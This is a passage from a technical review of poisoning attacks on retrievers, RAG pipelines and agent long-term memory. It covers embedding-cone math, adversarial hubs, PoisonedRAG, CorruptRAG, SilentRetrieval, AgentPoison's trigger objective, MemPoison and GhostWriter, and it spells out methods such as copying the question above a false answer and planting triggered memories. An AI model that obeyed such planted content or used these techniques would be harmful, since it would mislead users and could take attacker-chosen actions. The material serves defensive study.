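Unrelated texts then have an average cosine of $A$. If a relevant passage's individual direction has a cosine of $r$ with the query's, its total score is $A + (1-A)r$. A passage placed exactly on the shared direction scores $\sqrt{A}$ with every query. It outranks the relevant passage when

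$$\sqrt{A} > A + (1-A)r, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad r < \frac{\sqrt{A}}{1+\sqrt{A}}$$

In a narrow cone with $A = 0.64$, a relevant passage with $r = 0.4$ scores 0.784 and the central passage scores 0.80. In a wide space with $A = 0.01$, the same relevant passage scores 0.406 and the central one only 0.10. The central passage outranks a relevant one only when $r$ is below a threshold that never rises above 0.5, so a legitimate passage that closely matches the query still ranks higher even in a very narrow cone. This fits the earlier finding that a single passage aimed at queries on all subjects had almost no effect on most retrievers. When the queries share a topic, their individual directions also overlap, and the attacker can match those as well.

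The table uses Ben-Tov and Sharif's figures for eight retrievers that rank by cosine similarity. The middle column is a rough measure of anisotropy, because it compares a statement with queries instead of comparing random texts with one another.

| Retriever | Cosine of unrelated statement and query | Top-ten success, ten passages per topic |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 70.4% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 45.0% |
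| GTE-ModernBERT | 0.373 | 53.5% |
| Stella | 0.196 | 20.3% |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.132 | 43.0% |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 37.9% |
| aMPNet | 0.001 | 26.5% |

E5 and the last two rows fit the theory, but Arctic is the easiest of the eight to attack despite a fairly low value. *MemPoison* (2026), which attacks agents' stored memories, found a similar overall trend using 5,000 random text pairs. E5 was again among the easier targets, and MiniLM and aMPNet were harder.

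In their 2026 study of retrievers built on large language models, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between average cosine similarity and poisoning success on MS MARCO. The correlation covers seven retrievers and excludes Contriever, whose vector lengths would distort the result. With 50 planted passages, the success rate was below 1% on four of the seven, so the correlation depends largely on the other three. The study also measured how evenly embeddings use the available dimensions. On two of three collections, poisoning was more successful against retrievers with more even use, the opposite of what one might expect, but the correlations were not statistically significant.

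Li and colleagues then tried to widen the cone by fine-tuning a small Qwen3 retriever with an added penalty on the cosine similarity between documents. On a finance collection, average similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139 and search quality stayed the same. But the retriever did not become consistently more stable when they misspelled, reordered or reworded the queries.

That experiment did not test poisoning, so the main question remains open. In the simplified model above, removing the shared direction would eliminate the central passage's advantage without changing the order of honest passages. Widening the cone could therefore make poisoning harder without helping a retriever handle typos.

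### Hubs in text and image search

A hub is a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. For an item $p$ and a set of queries $Q$, the number of top-k lists that contain it is

$$N_k(p) = \left|\{\, q \in Q : p \in \text{Top-}k(q) \,\}\right|$$

In a collection of $M$ items, the average $N_k$ is $k|Q|/M$, and a hub's count is far above that. Hubs occur naturally in spaces with many dimensions, but an attacker can also create one by moving an item's embedding towards the mean of many query embeddings.

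In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) created an adversarial hub, an image altered to rank first for many captions. They used ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and audio in a shared space, to search 5,000 images with 25,000 captions. An image ranked first for five captions on average, and the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. They then adjusted an ordinary image's pixels by at most 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255 to bring its embedding closer to the mean embedding of 100 random captions. The altered image ranked first for 21,136 captions, or 84.5%.

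One altered image could do so well because it was closer to a typical caption than the correct image was. Its average cosine with the captions was 0.392, compared with 0.311 between captions and their correct images. Captions had an average cosine of 0.454 with the mean caption, close to the 0.47 that the cone model predicts from the average cosine of 0.219 between random captions (√0.219 ≈ 0.47).

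Text search is harder to attack in this way because tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. ImageBind also embeds images and captions far apart. A random image and caption had an average cosine similarity of 0.014, compared with 0.292 for two images, and even correct image-caption pairs had low similarity. When the queries were images, the altered images ranked first only 5.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separation between images and captions is the reason.

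Their attack was even stronger on narrow targets. When they divided the captions into 1,000 groups of similar meaning and made hubs for individual groups, those hubs ranked first for 100% of their target captions. A known defense against natural hubs compares items with a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that matches too many of them. It cut the general hubs' first-place rate from 85.1% to 0.0%, but left the rate for single-group hubs at 95.3%. Single-group hubs are close to few typical queries, so the defense rarely detects them.

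Using one vector per text may be part of the weakness. ColBERTv2 instead keeps a vector for each token and compares the query's tokens with the passage's. Gupta found it more resistant to gibberish, with relevant passages scoring higher on average on five of seven collections. The token vectors may not be the reason, since ColBERTv2 differs from the other retrievers in other ways too.

### Retrievers built on large language models

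Li and colleagues compared six retrievers built on large language models with two older encoders. They used HotFlip with full access to the weights to write passages of 50 tokens, then measured how often at least one reached the top 20 for queries not used in the attack. The table shows success rates with 50 planted passages in three collections of millions of documents.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
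|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO (older encoder) | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 (older encoder) | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (8 billion parameters) | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

BGE-M3 is a fairer comparison for the newer retrievers than Contriever, because Contriever uses the dot product. The newer retrievers resisted poisoning better than BGE-M3 in most cases, but DIVER and ReasonEmbed did worse on MS MARCO. The underlying language model alone does not explain the differences, since ReasonEmbed started from a Qwen3 model of the same size as Qwen3-Embedding yet was easier to poison on all three collections. ReasonEmbed's training for difficult reasoning questions may have made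 it somewhat less robust, though ReasonIR also had such training and resisted well.

GTE-Qwen2's developers have not published enough about its training to explain its result. One possible cause is that each token's representation depends on the words both before and after it, whereas many language models use only the words before. Li and colleagues converted a small Qwen3 retriever to work in both directions and found no consistent gain in robustness, but they note that the change may need much more training than they gave it. A suitable passage may also exist even when the score is 0%, since HotFlip may have failed to find it.

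These rates are lower than GASLITE's 100% success in the single-query test against Qwen3-Embedding, but the tasks were very different. In that test, the attacker knew the query's exact wording, and copying the query into the passage also worked 100% of the time. When the attacker knew only the topic, success averaged 43.0%, ranging from 25.8% for iPhones to 74.2% for Harry Potter. Li and colleagues targeted varied queries, the hardest of the three tasks.

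Targeting a broader range of queries can by itself cause a drop this large. On E5, GASLITE succeeded on 100% of known queries, on 70.4% of topic queries using ten passages, and on 9.5% of varied queries using 100 passages.

Measured vulnerability also depends on the strength of the attack. Zhong and colleagues' 2023 attack adapted HotFlip to retrieval. With 100 passages and varied queries, it reached the top ten for 1.4% of queries on E5 and 2.3% on the MS MARCO version of Contriever, compared with 9.5% and 53.9% for GASLITE. Li and colleagues used an improved version of HotFlip, but their results may still understate what a better optimiser could do. The Qwen3 model they attacked was also more than ten times larger than the one GASLITE attacked. Neither study ran GASLITE on the larger model with varied queries, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from each factor.

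Chang and colleagues found that their attack almost always succeeded on embedding models of all sizes and designs, and concluded that better-performing models are no safer. The document collection mattered more than the model. The attack was hardest where many legitimate documents closely matched the query, and it never failed on NFCorpus, a medical collection whose legitimate documents matched the queries only weakly.

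### Attacking a retriever through another model

Passages made for one older encoder rarely worked on another, and the same was true of newer retrievers. Li and colleagues tested passages made for each of their eight retrievers on the other seven, using 50 passages per collection, and every success rate was below 1%. Even Contriever, the easiest to attack directly, almost never retrieved passages made for the others. GASLITE passages transferred better between related models such as Arctic and E5, since Arctic's developers started from E5.

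How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the models involved. Zhang and colleagues used substitute models to make altered images, which ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind but only 0.2% on AudioCLIP, another model that embeds several kinds of input. *MemPoison* also reports stronger transfer to E5 than to aMPNet.

An attacker may not need to transfer an attack from another model if the embedding service offers a public interface. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the TROPT toolkit against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and the ten passages they added to the MS MARCO collection reached the top results for most Harry Potter queries.

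### What scale and adversarial training buy

The Qwen3 embedding family comes in three sizes, so researchers can study the effect of scale with fewer other differences between models. In Li and colleagues' test with 50 planted passages, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for the one with 8 billion. It also fell on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions the middle model resisted the attack slightly better than the largest. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one model family and one attack, and they don't show whether suitable passages became rarer or just harder for HotFlip to find.

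*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of scale in much smaller models, with up to 87 million parameters. With standard training, larger models tended to be more robust, but the improvement was too erratic to predict. The attack replaced important words in existing documents with synonyms to raise their rank, so the results may not carry over to planted passages.

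Adversarial training, which adds attacked documents to the training examples, made models of every size more robust and made robustness improve consistently with scale. It gave the best robustness of the training methods Liu and colleagues compared, but poor ordinary search quality. They fitted curves to estimate the loss that would remain however much training data they added. For ordinary searches, the estimate was 0.05 with standard training and 0.28 with adversarial training.

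Zhang and colleagues point out that a retriever must react to small differences between inputs to tell legitimate items apart, and that attackers exploit this sensitivity. Reducing it to block attacks is therefore likely to make retrieval somewhat less accurate.

Liu and colleagues reduced the cost by adjusting the balance between the two goals during training. Their loss combines a robustness term $\ell_R$ and an ordinary search term $\ell_E$:

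$$L = \omega\,\ell_R + (1-\omega)\,\ell_E$$

The weight $\omega$ changes at each step according to the ratio of the two losses. They estimated that, on a budget of $5,000, this made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it is with standard training. They also calculated that improving both robustness and search quality by 10% over a leading 7-billion-parameter retriever through scale alone would take a model of about 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. This estimate extrapolates very far from the models they tested, which had fewer than 100 million parameters.

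*RAGuard* tested adversarial training against corpus poisoning, with mixed results. When planted passages made up 10% of the collection, the training raised the retriever's top-five recall from 0.259 to 0.319 and lowered attack success from 10.1% to 7.2%. At 5% poisoning, attack success rose from 6.1% to 9.1%. Each test had only 33 to 190 queries open to attack, so the three-point rise amounts to one to six queries.

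## Fluent passages that rank highly without visible tampering

An attacker who knows roughly what a user will ask can often skip the gradient-based search that HotFlip and GASLITE use. A passage that repeats the question and then answers it falsely already has an embedding close to the question's, and it reads like ordinary prose.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose a passage's embedding points in the direction of the sum of two unit vectors, $q$ for the copied question and $u$ for the false statement, and that the cosine between them is $c$. The passage's similarity to the question is then

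$$\cos(q,\, q+u) = \frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

A false statement with $c = 0.6$ scores 0.60 on its own and 0.89 with the question above it. If the best legitimate passage scores 0.80, the statement outranks it only with the question attached. In this model, any statement with $c$ above 0.28 outranks that passage once the question is copied above it.

Real encoders don't simply add up the parts of a text, but the model helps explain why Ben-Tov and Sharif's copied queries sometimes failed to reach the top ten. Their fixed malicious statement was unrelated to most of the queries, so $c$ was low. A false answer to the query shares its topic and most of its names, so it moves the embedding away from the query much less.

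### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, turned this into a general recipe. They set two conditions for a planted passage. The retrieval condition is that the passage reaches the top-k for the target question. The generation condition is that a language model given only this passage as context produces the attacker's answer. The two can conflict, since a passage that is nothing but the question will be retrieved but contains no answer. They therefore split the passage $P$ into two parts and joined them end to end:

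$$P = S \oplus I$$

The attacker writes $I$ first. To do this, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a text of about 30 words that would lead a reader to the chosen answer, then tested it by giving a model the text and the question. If the model answered differently, they tried again. On average, this took fewer than three attempts. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the answer "Tim Cook", GPT-4 wrote a short news item about Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI.

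The other part, $S$, gets the passage retrieved. A black-box attacker uses the question itself as $S$, while a white-box attacker starts from the question and optimises it with HotFlip. With five planted passages per question and the top five retrieved passages given to Google's PaLM 2, the copied question gave answer success rates of 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. The optimised versions did no better, at 97%, 94% and 90%. Optimisation got slightly more passages retrieved on two of the three collections, but Zou and colleagues suspect that it also made the passages' meaning less clear.

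The headline figures come from a setup that favored the attacker. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so the model often received only planted text. The questions were short and factual, 100 from each collection, and the language models are now several generations old. When Zou and colleagues attacked an agent that could search repeatedly, the attack's answer success rates were 72%, 58% and 52%.

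However, the attacker doesn't have to predict the exact wording of a question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question before the search, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.

### A single passage that poses as a correction

An attacker who can insert one passage per question has to make the model give a false answer even when it also sees accurate passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack designed for this case. Its passage opens with the question, dismisses the correct answer as a mistake found in many outdated texts, and says that the latest data confirm the attacker's answer. The attacker must know the correct answer to discredit it, but can usually get it by asking the system.

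With one planted passage per question on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's black-box version changed GPT-4o's answer 52% of the time, and CorruptRAG changed it 89% of the time. The retriever found nearly all the passages from both attacks (99% and 98%), so CorruptRAG's higher success rate came from the text's effect on the model rather than better ranking. CorruptRAG was about as effective when the model received 30 passages as when it received five.

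The copied question seems to influence the language model as well as the retriever. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues moved it from the start of the passage to the end, GPT-4o-mini still received the passage for 98% of questions, but the answer success rate fell from 97% to 78%.

CorruptRAG's basic template is stilted, so a second version uses a language model to rewrite it as a smoother statement, which can also affect answers to related questions. Neither version contains an instruction for a detector to find. A language model asked to spot malicious text caught 95% of passages containing injected commands but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 20% of harmless ones. Honest writers also say when earlier information is out of date, and Kumar and Sahaym (2026) point out in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that several attacks therefore imitate legitimate updates.

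Tran and colleagues describe other black-box attacks that produce natural-looking documents. One of them, AuthChain, writes a self-contained chain of evidence and adds signals of authority.

### SilentRetrieval

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, returned to gradients but required the result to be fluent. The attack measures fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. It starts from the top-ranked honest passage for the target query, trimmed or extended to about 100 tokens, and looks for a version $d$ that maximises

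$$\mathrm{sim}(E(q), E(d)) - \lambda \max(0,\ \mathrm{PPL}(d) - \tau)$$

Here $\mathrm{PPL}(d)$ is the perplexity under GPT-2, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 50. About 95% of genuine Natural Questions passages fall within this limit. A passage with a perplexity of 45 has no penalty, and one with 60 loses one point of similarity. The search also rejects any candidate above the limit. At each step it changes three tokens together, because replacing a noun may require a different adjective or verb beside it.

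In the second stage, Llama 2 continues the passage with a sentence that states the attacker's answer in the same style. The attack samples up to five such sentences and keeps the best one that implies the answer, stays on topic and leaves the whole passage fluent.

The first stage prepares the passage for the false sentence. When Qian skipped this stage and added the sentence directly to the honest passage, which had ranked first, the result reached the top ten for only 38.2% of queries. With both stages, the retrieval success rate was 84.6% on a Natural Questions collection of 361,000 passages and 81.3% on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO.

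Qian compared the attack with reimplementations of four others, including Joint-GCG, which optimises a passage against the retriever and the language model at once. The table gives results on Natural Questions with one planted passage per query, Contriever as the retriever and Llama 2 as the language model. GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. Honest passages had an average perplexity of 28.4.

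| Attack | Retrieval success, top ten | Answer success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues' 2023 attack | 72.3% | 38.4% | 847.2 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 48.2% | 412.6 |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 44.1% | 38.6 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 156.3 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% | 32.4 |

Qian's comparison shows that SilentRetrieval is more fluent than other optimised attacks, but not that optimisation beats copying the question into the passage. Qian probably ran the gradient-based variant of PoisonedRAG, because its perplexity of 412.6 is far too high for a question followed by GPT-4's prose, and each passage took 12 minutes, whereas copying a question takes no time. When Kumar and Sahaym applied a perplexity threshold to PoisonedRAG's published Natural Questions passages, it missed every one, with or without the copied question. Qian also left out CorruptRAG because of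 code availability.

Ten annotators with experience in language research flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's passages as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of honest passages and 83.3% of those from the 2023 attack. The difference between SilentRetrieval and honest passages was not statistically significant, but with 150 documents of each kind, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The attack weakened gradually as the collection grew. Retrieval success was 79.3% among five million passages, where planted text made up 0.069% of the collection, and 74.2% among 21 million, where it made up 0.016%. These percentages understate the effort the attack requires, because Qian planted 3,452 passages in every collection, one for each target query, and the share shrank only because genuine text was added. Still, the result shows that a well-matched passage can be retrieved even when it competes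 with millions of others. The answer success rate fell faster, from 57.5% in the main test to 41.5% in the largest collection, perhaps because the model received better genuine evidence alongside the planted passage.

Each passage also ranks highly for only a few queries. Passages optimised for two related queries reached the top ten for 76.3% of them, and those optimised for five did so for 58.4%.

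Qian then searched the same poisoned collection with five other retrievers. The attack had been optimised on a substitute model and had not queried any of them. Retrieval success averaged 64.7%, ranging from 57.2% on Cohere's commercial embedding model to 72.8% on DPR, far above the near-zero rates that Li and colleagues found for HotFlip passages. SilentRetrieval probably transfers better because it starts with relevant prose and keeps it readable, so much of its similarity comes from meaning that other retrievers also capture.

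Passages that copy the question transfer even more easily between retrievers, since nothing in them depends on the retriever. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, 96% to 98% of such passages reached the top five on each of three retrievers.

### What a relevance score could be expected to demote

These attacks differ in how much a passage's rank depends on its content. Zou and colleagues tested several kinds of planted text, each with five passages per question, Contriever as the retriever and PaLM 2 as the language model. Their results on Natural Questions distinguish whether a passage is retrieved from whether the model's answer reflects it.

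| Planted text | Planted passages that reached the top five | Answer success |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish | 99% | 1% |
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false text without the question | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false text | 96% | 97% |

Gibberish is the simplest case because it clearly doesn't help answer the question. The retriever is meant to score relevance, so a high score for gibberish is an error that a better relevance model should correct. The gibberish almost never produced the attacker's answer, but it can still displace useful passages.

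A question copied above a lie is partly an error of the same kind. The copy tells the reader nothing new, yet it doubled the share of passages retrieved in this test. A scorer could reasonably ignore the copy and judge what remains, but the remaining text is still on topic. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's published passages, and 93% of them were still retrieved. Their collection had only about 24,000 documents and they counted the top ten, which probably explains much of the difference from the 48% in the table. How much the copy matters depends on the competition. (It also matters for testing defenses, because a filter may learn to recognise the copied question and little else.)

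A well-written false article, such as one stating that a drug is safe in pregnancy when it is not, can address the question directly and in detail. A relevance score that ranks it highly is working as intended. Many benchmarks count a passage as relevant only if it contains the correct answer, but a ranking model could apply that standard only if it already had the answer or could check the claim against other evidence. Similarity provides neither the answer nor a way to check it, and the retrievers that Wu and colleagues tested were close to chance at picking the true sentence among four similar ones.

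The last case is an honest page edited for search visibility. Suppose a pharmacy adds the heading "Can I take ibuprofen with aspirin?" above an accurate answer. PoisonedRAG makes the same edit, and it raises similarity for the same reason in both cases. The heading also helps readers find the answer. A rule that penalized copied questions would demote accurate FAQ pages too, so a copied question alone is poor evidence of an attack.

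Hardening relevance can therefore mean removing the rank a passage gains from its form and keeping the rank it gains from its content. One way to picture this standard is to restate each passage plainly and score the restatement. Gibberish would leave nothing to score. A passage that begins with a copy of the question would lose the advantage it gained from the copy, whether the text that follows is a lie or an honest answer. The false article would keep its score, because demoting it requires a judgement about its truth or its source, and a retriever that scores only similarity has no information about either.

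### Planted text in live AI search

Reporters and researchers documented fictional or planted text reaching AI search answers in 2026, but none of the accounts described here establishes that embedding similarity was the cause. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) recounts a case from the news organisation ProPublica. While finishing a story, he came to think he had missed something major, but a real company's fictional website and unreliable answers from Google's search engine had misled him. A user in this position can see the website and the answer but not how the search engine chose its sources.

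Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. To avoid changing the live web, they altered search results before they reached the agent. In one example, they added 12 words praising an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the search snippet for a Reddit page about food in Austin. The agent's report recommended the restaurant and cited Reddit. Across their tests, when the search returned a single altered snippet, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned the attacker's chosen product or place.

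This attack needs no knowledge of the embedding model, because it adds text to a page that already ranks well. After an early version of the work became public, several online communities told Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov that they had been targeted by content meant to manipulate AI answers. Those reports are evidence of attempts but don't show how often the attempts changed an answer.

The clearest evidence from live systems is a controlled test reported in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026, the researchers published articles about an invented concept, an opinion and an invented product on nine public platforms, such as Medium and the Chinese site Zhihu. Each article contained distinctive, traceable phrases. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity, had cited an article about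 the invented concept.

A citation often had little effect on the answer. From the day each service first cited the articles, 62.9% of responses about the invented concept cited them, but only 32.2% contained one of the traceable phrases. For the opinion topic, which people had already discussed widely, the figures were 18.8% and 3.5%. An invented concept is an easy target because no legitimate page competes with it, so these results are weak evidence about whether an attacker could displace a well-established fact.

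Liu, Hong and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm sold "generative engine optimisation", which aims to make clients more visible in AI answers. It produced 13 public posts, and within an hour one AI search service cited the material and repeated phrases that had not appeared in its answers before the purchase. A single purchase shows that the service exists and can work, but not how reliably it works.

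Liu, Hong and colleagues' comparison of publishing sites is the best available evidence about the cause. They posted matched articles on sites that the AI services often cited and on sites that the services seldom cited. Articles on the often-cited sites appeared in answers sooner. On the other sites, the most successful topic needed 20 posts before a service cited one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog earned no citation within a week. Because the articles were closely matched, similarity to the query is unlikely to explain this gap, and the choice of site probably mattered more. Embedding similarity may still have helped decide which pages the services considered, but the researchers could observe only the finished answers and their citations.

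## Poisoning the memory that an agent retrieves from

An agent with long-term memory searches a collection that it wrote itself. After a conversation or task, a language model selects what to keep, and the memory system stores it as a summary, a list of facts or a record of the steps taken. In a later session, the system typically embeds the new request, finds the closest entries and adds them to the model's input before the agent acts.

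The attacker has less control over the stored text than in ordinary corpus poisoning, because someone who sends the agent an email or edits a web page it reads doesn't write the memory entry; the agent does. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email saying that a colleague has a new address. The agent notes the address, and weeks later it sends the user's message for that colleague to the attacker.

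Such an attack succeeds only if the agent writes the attacker's content to memory, retrieves it for a later request and acts on it. Studies of memory poisoning therefore measure the share of attempts in which the attacker's content survives in what the agent stores, as well as the retrieval and answer success rates.

### AgentPoison

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simpler case, in which the attacker can add records directly to the memory. Each record pairs a past request with the action the agent took. The system retrieves the records whose requests are closest to the new one, and the model uses them as examples. To create a malicious record, the attacker inserts a trigger into an ordinary request and pairs that request with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent.

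GASLITE and similar attacks move a passage's embedding towards those of queries that users will write anyway. AgentPoison needs a trigger in both the user's request and the planted records, which lets the attacker move the embeddings of both to a region that holds no benign records. Requests without the trigger keep their original embeddings, so the agent handles them normally.

Let $x$ be the trigger, $q_1, \dots, q_n$ a sample of requests and $q_j \oplus x$ a request with the trigger inserted. The attack looks for the trigger that minimises

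$$L_{\text{uni}}(x) + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{tar}}(x) \le \eta_{\text{tar}}, \;\; L_{\text{coh}}(x) \le \eta_{\text{coh}}$$

The uniqueness term $L_{\text{uni}}$ rewards distance from the honest records. The attacker groups those records into $N$ clusters with centres $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and measures how far the triggered requests lie from them:

$$L_{\text{uni}}(x) = -\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert E(q_j \oplus x) - c_m \rVert$$

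The compactness term $L_{\text{cpt}}$ is the average distance between the triggered requests and their own mean, $\bar{e}(x)$:

$$L_{\text{cpt}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert E(q_j \oplus x) - \bar{e}(x) \rVert$$

The attack needs both terms. If the triggered requests were far from the honest records but scattered, a new one might be far from the planted records too. If they were close together but among honest records, those records could rank as high as the planted ones. For vectors of length one, a distance $d$ corresponds to a cosine of $1 - d^2/2$. Suppose triggered texts are 0.3 apart and every honest record is at least 1.0 away from them. Planted records then score about 0.96 and honest ones at most 0.50, regardless of what else is in the request.

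The other two terms only have to stay below a limit. $L_{\text{tar}}$ is the negative of the average probability that the model takes the attacker's action when given the planted examples. $L_{\text{coh}}$ measures how improbable the triggered request is under GPT-2, so a low value means the text reads naturally. The search swaps tokens much as HotFlip does, but develops several candidate triggers at once.

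Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages and 2 among a health-records agent's 700 experiences. On average, every retrieved example was a planted one in 81.2% of tests, a stricter standard than one planted passage in the top-k. Accuracy without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point. In one configuration of the question-answering agent, removing the uniqueness term reduced retrieval success from 65.5% to 25.5%, and removing the compactness term reduced it to 38.6%.

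The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the rate of successful retrieval. The harmful outcome occurred in 62.6% of tests, and even that may overstate the attack's effect. In one configuration, the health-records agent chose the attacker's action in 7.7% of the cases where retrieval had succeeded, yet the harmful outcome occurred in 68.9% of all tests, so the planted examples can hardly explain most of those outcomes. Some of the apparent successes were probably ordinary errors, since that agent got only 32.8% of its tasks right with no attack.

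### What selective memory changes

Many memory systems process text before storing it. Mem0 and LangMem extract facts from a conversation, and A-Mem writes linked notes with tags and summaries. *MemPoison* describes three ways this processing can defeat a trigger-based attack. The extracting model may discard the trigger as noise. It may store the trigger and the harmful claim as separate facts, so that a request containing the trigger retrieves the trigger without the claim. Or it may reword the trigger, so that the stored version no longer matches the one in the request.

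*MemPoison* has a countermeasure for each. A linking sentence makes the claim depend on the trigger, so the extractor is more likely to keep them together as one fact. The attack also optimises the trigger to resemble the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they summarise. It measures this resemblance with a separate model trained to recognise names.

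The remaining two terms place the triggered texts in embedding space, as in AgentPoison. One pulls them into a tight cluster. The other keeps them at least a distance $\delta$ from the centres of the honest clusters:

$$L_{\text{iso}} = \text{average of } \max\left(0,\; \delta - \lVert E(\text{triggered text}) - c_m \rVert\right)$$

This term drops to zero once the distance reaches $\delta$, whereas AgentPoison's uniqueness term rewards any extra distance.

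The researchers tested the attack on a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent, each with 2,000 legitimate memories. They planted one memory through one message. The table shows how often the personal assistant followed the planted claim when responding to a triggered request. MINJA, an earlier attack, works through ordinary conversation but needs separate text for each target question.

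| Attack | Text stored unchanged | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| *MemPoison*'s trigger without the linking sentence | 91% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| *MemPoison* | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

AgentPoison was designed for an attacker with direct access to the memory, and the researchers had to adapt it to work through conversation, so its low scores don't mean that its triggers are badly optimised. The third row is more informative because it uses the same trigger as the fourth. Under Mem0, both the trigger and the claim survived extraction in half of the attempts, but the harmful memory never ranked first.

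Embedding similarity still matters after the planted content is stored. Without the clustering term, Mem0 stored the planted content 96% of the time, but that content ranked first for only 56% of triggered requests, down from 98%. The full attack succeeded 77% to 95% of the time across all three agents and three memory systems.

The attack still needs the trigger to appear in a later request. *MemPoison* suggests the attacker could hide the trigger in a document the user asks the agent to summarise, or choose wording the user is likely to use. Both are harder than waiting for a user to ask a common question.

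The model that decides what to store can also block the attack by not storing the planted content. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered from memories that another component had written, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes, an open-source agent, the same model also chose what to remember. It stored the planted content in 20% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 12%. The two tests used different agents and tasks, so the model's role may not explain the whole difference. With six other models, the attack on Hermes succeeded 71% to 100% of the time.

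### GhostWriter: planted notes without a trigger

GhostWriter (Torres et al., July 2026) needs no trigger in the user's request. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation and waits for the user to make a request on the same subject. To make the message more likely to be retrieved, the attacker rewords it until its average cosine similarity to typical texts on that subject is high enough. GASLITE has a similar objective, but GhostWriter's attacker rewrites ordinary prose and needs no access to the agent's embedding model.

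The researchers ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems with four language models. The agents wrote the planted content to memory about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. Retrieval averaged about 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but fell as low as 57% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less accurate at turning messages into memories.

ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks, acted on the planted content least often, between 28% and 63% of the time depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because it treats memories as examples rather than established facts. But ExpeL isn't safer in general, since it followed an ordinary injected command 92% of the time, while most of the other systems almost always ignored it.

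GhostWriter's planted notes had little competition, since each memory covered only five simulated working days. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, retested the attack with 1,000 honest memories, including some that contained the correct answers. Across 12 combinations of memory system and agent framework, the stored memory kept the attacker's aim in 41.8% of cases, the agent retrieved a memory derived from the planted text in 75.8%, and it acted as the attacker wanted in 32.0%. The retrieval rate can be higher than the storage rate because a memory counts as retrieved even if the harmful part is missing. Zang and colleagues used GhostWriter as a baseline for their own attack, so they had less reason to make it perform well.

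Zang and colleagues' experiments also show why high similarity is harder to achieve in a memory than in a document collection. Averaged over four attacks and four memory systems, optimising texts for retrieval reduced the share that survived being written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory system's rewriting then reduced the retrieval rate from 93.1% for the original text to 77.9% for the stored version. Their attack, PipePoison, tests each draft on a local copy of the whole pipeline and revises the draft to fix whichever stage is failing. Agents acted on its planted content in 73.4% of cases.

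### Which stage stops most attacks

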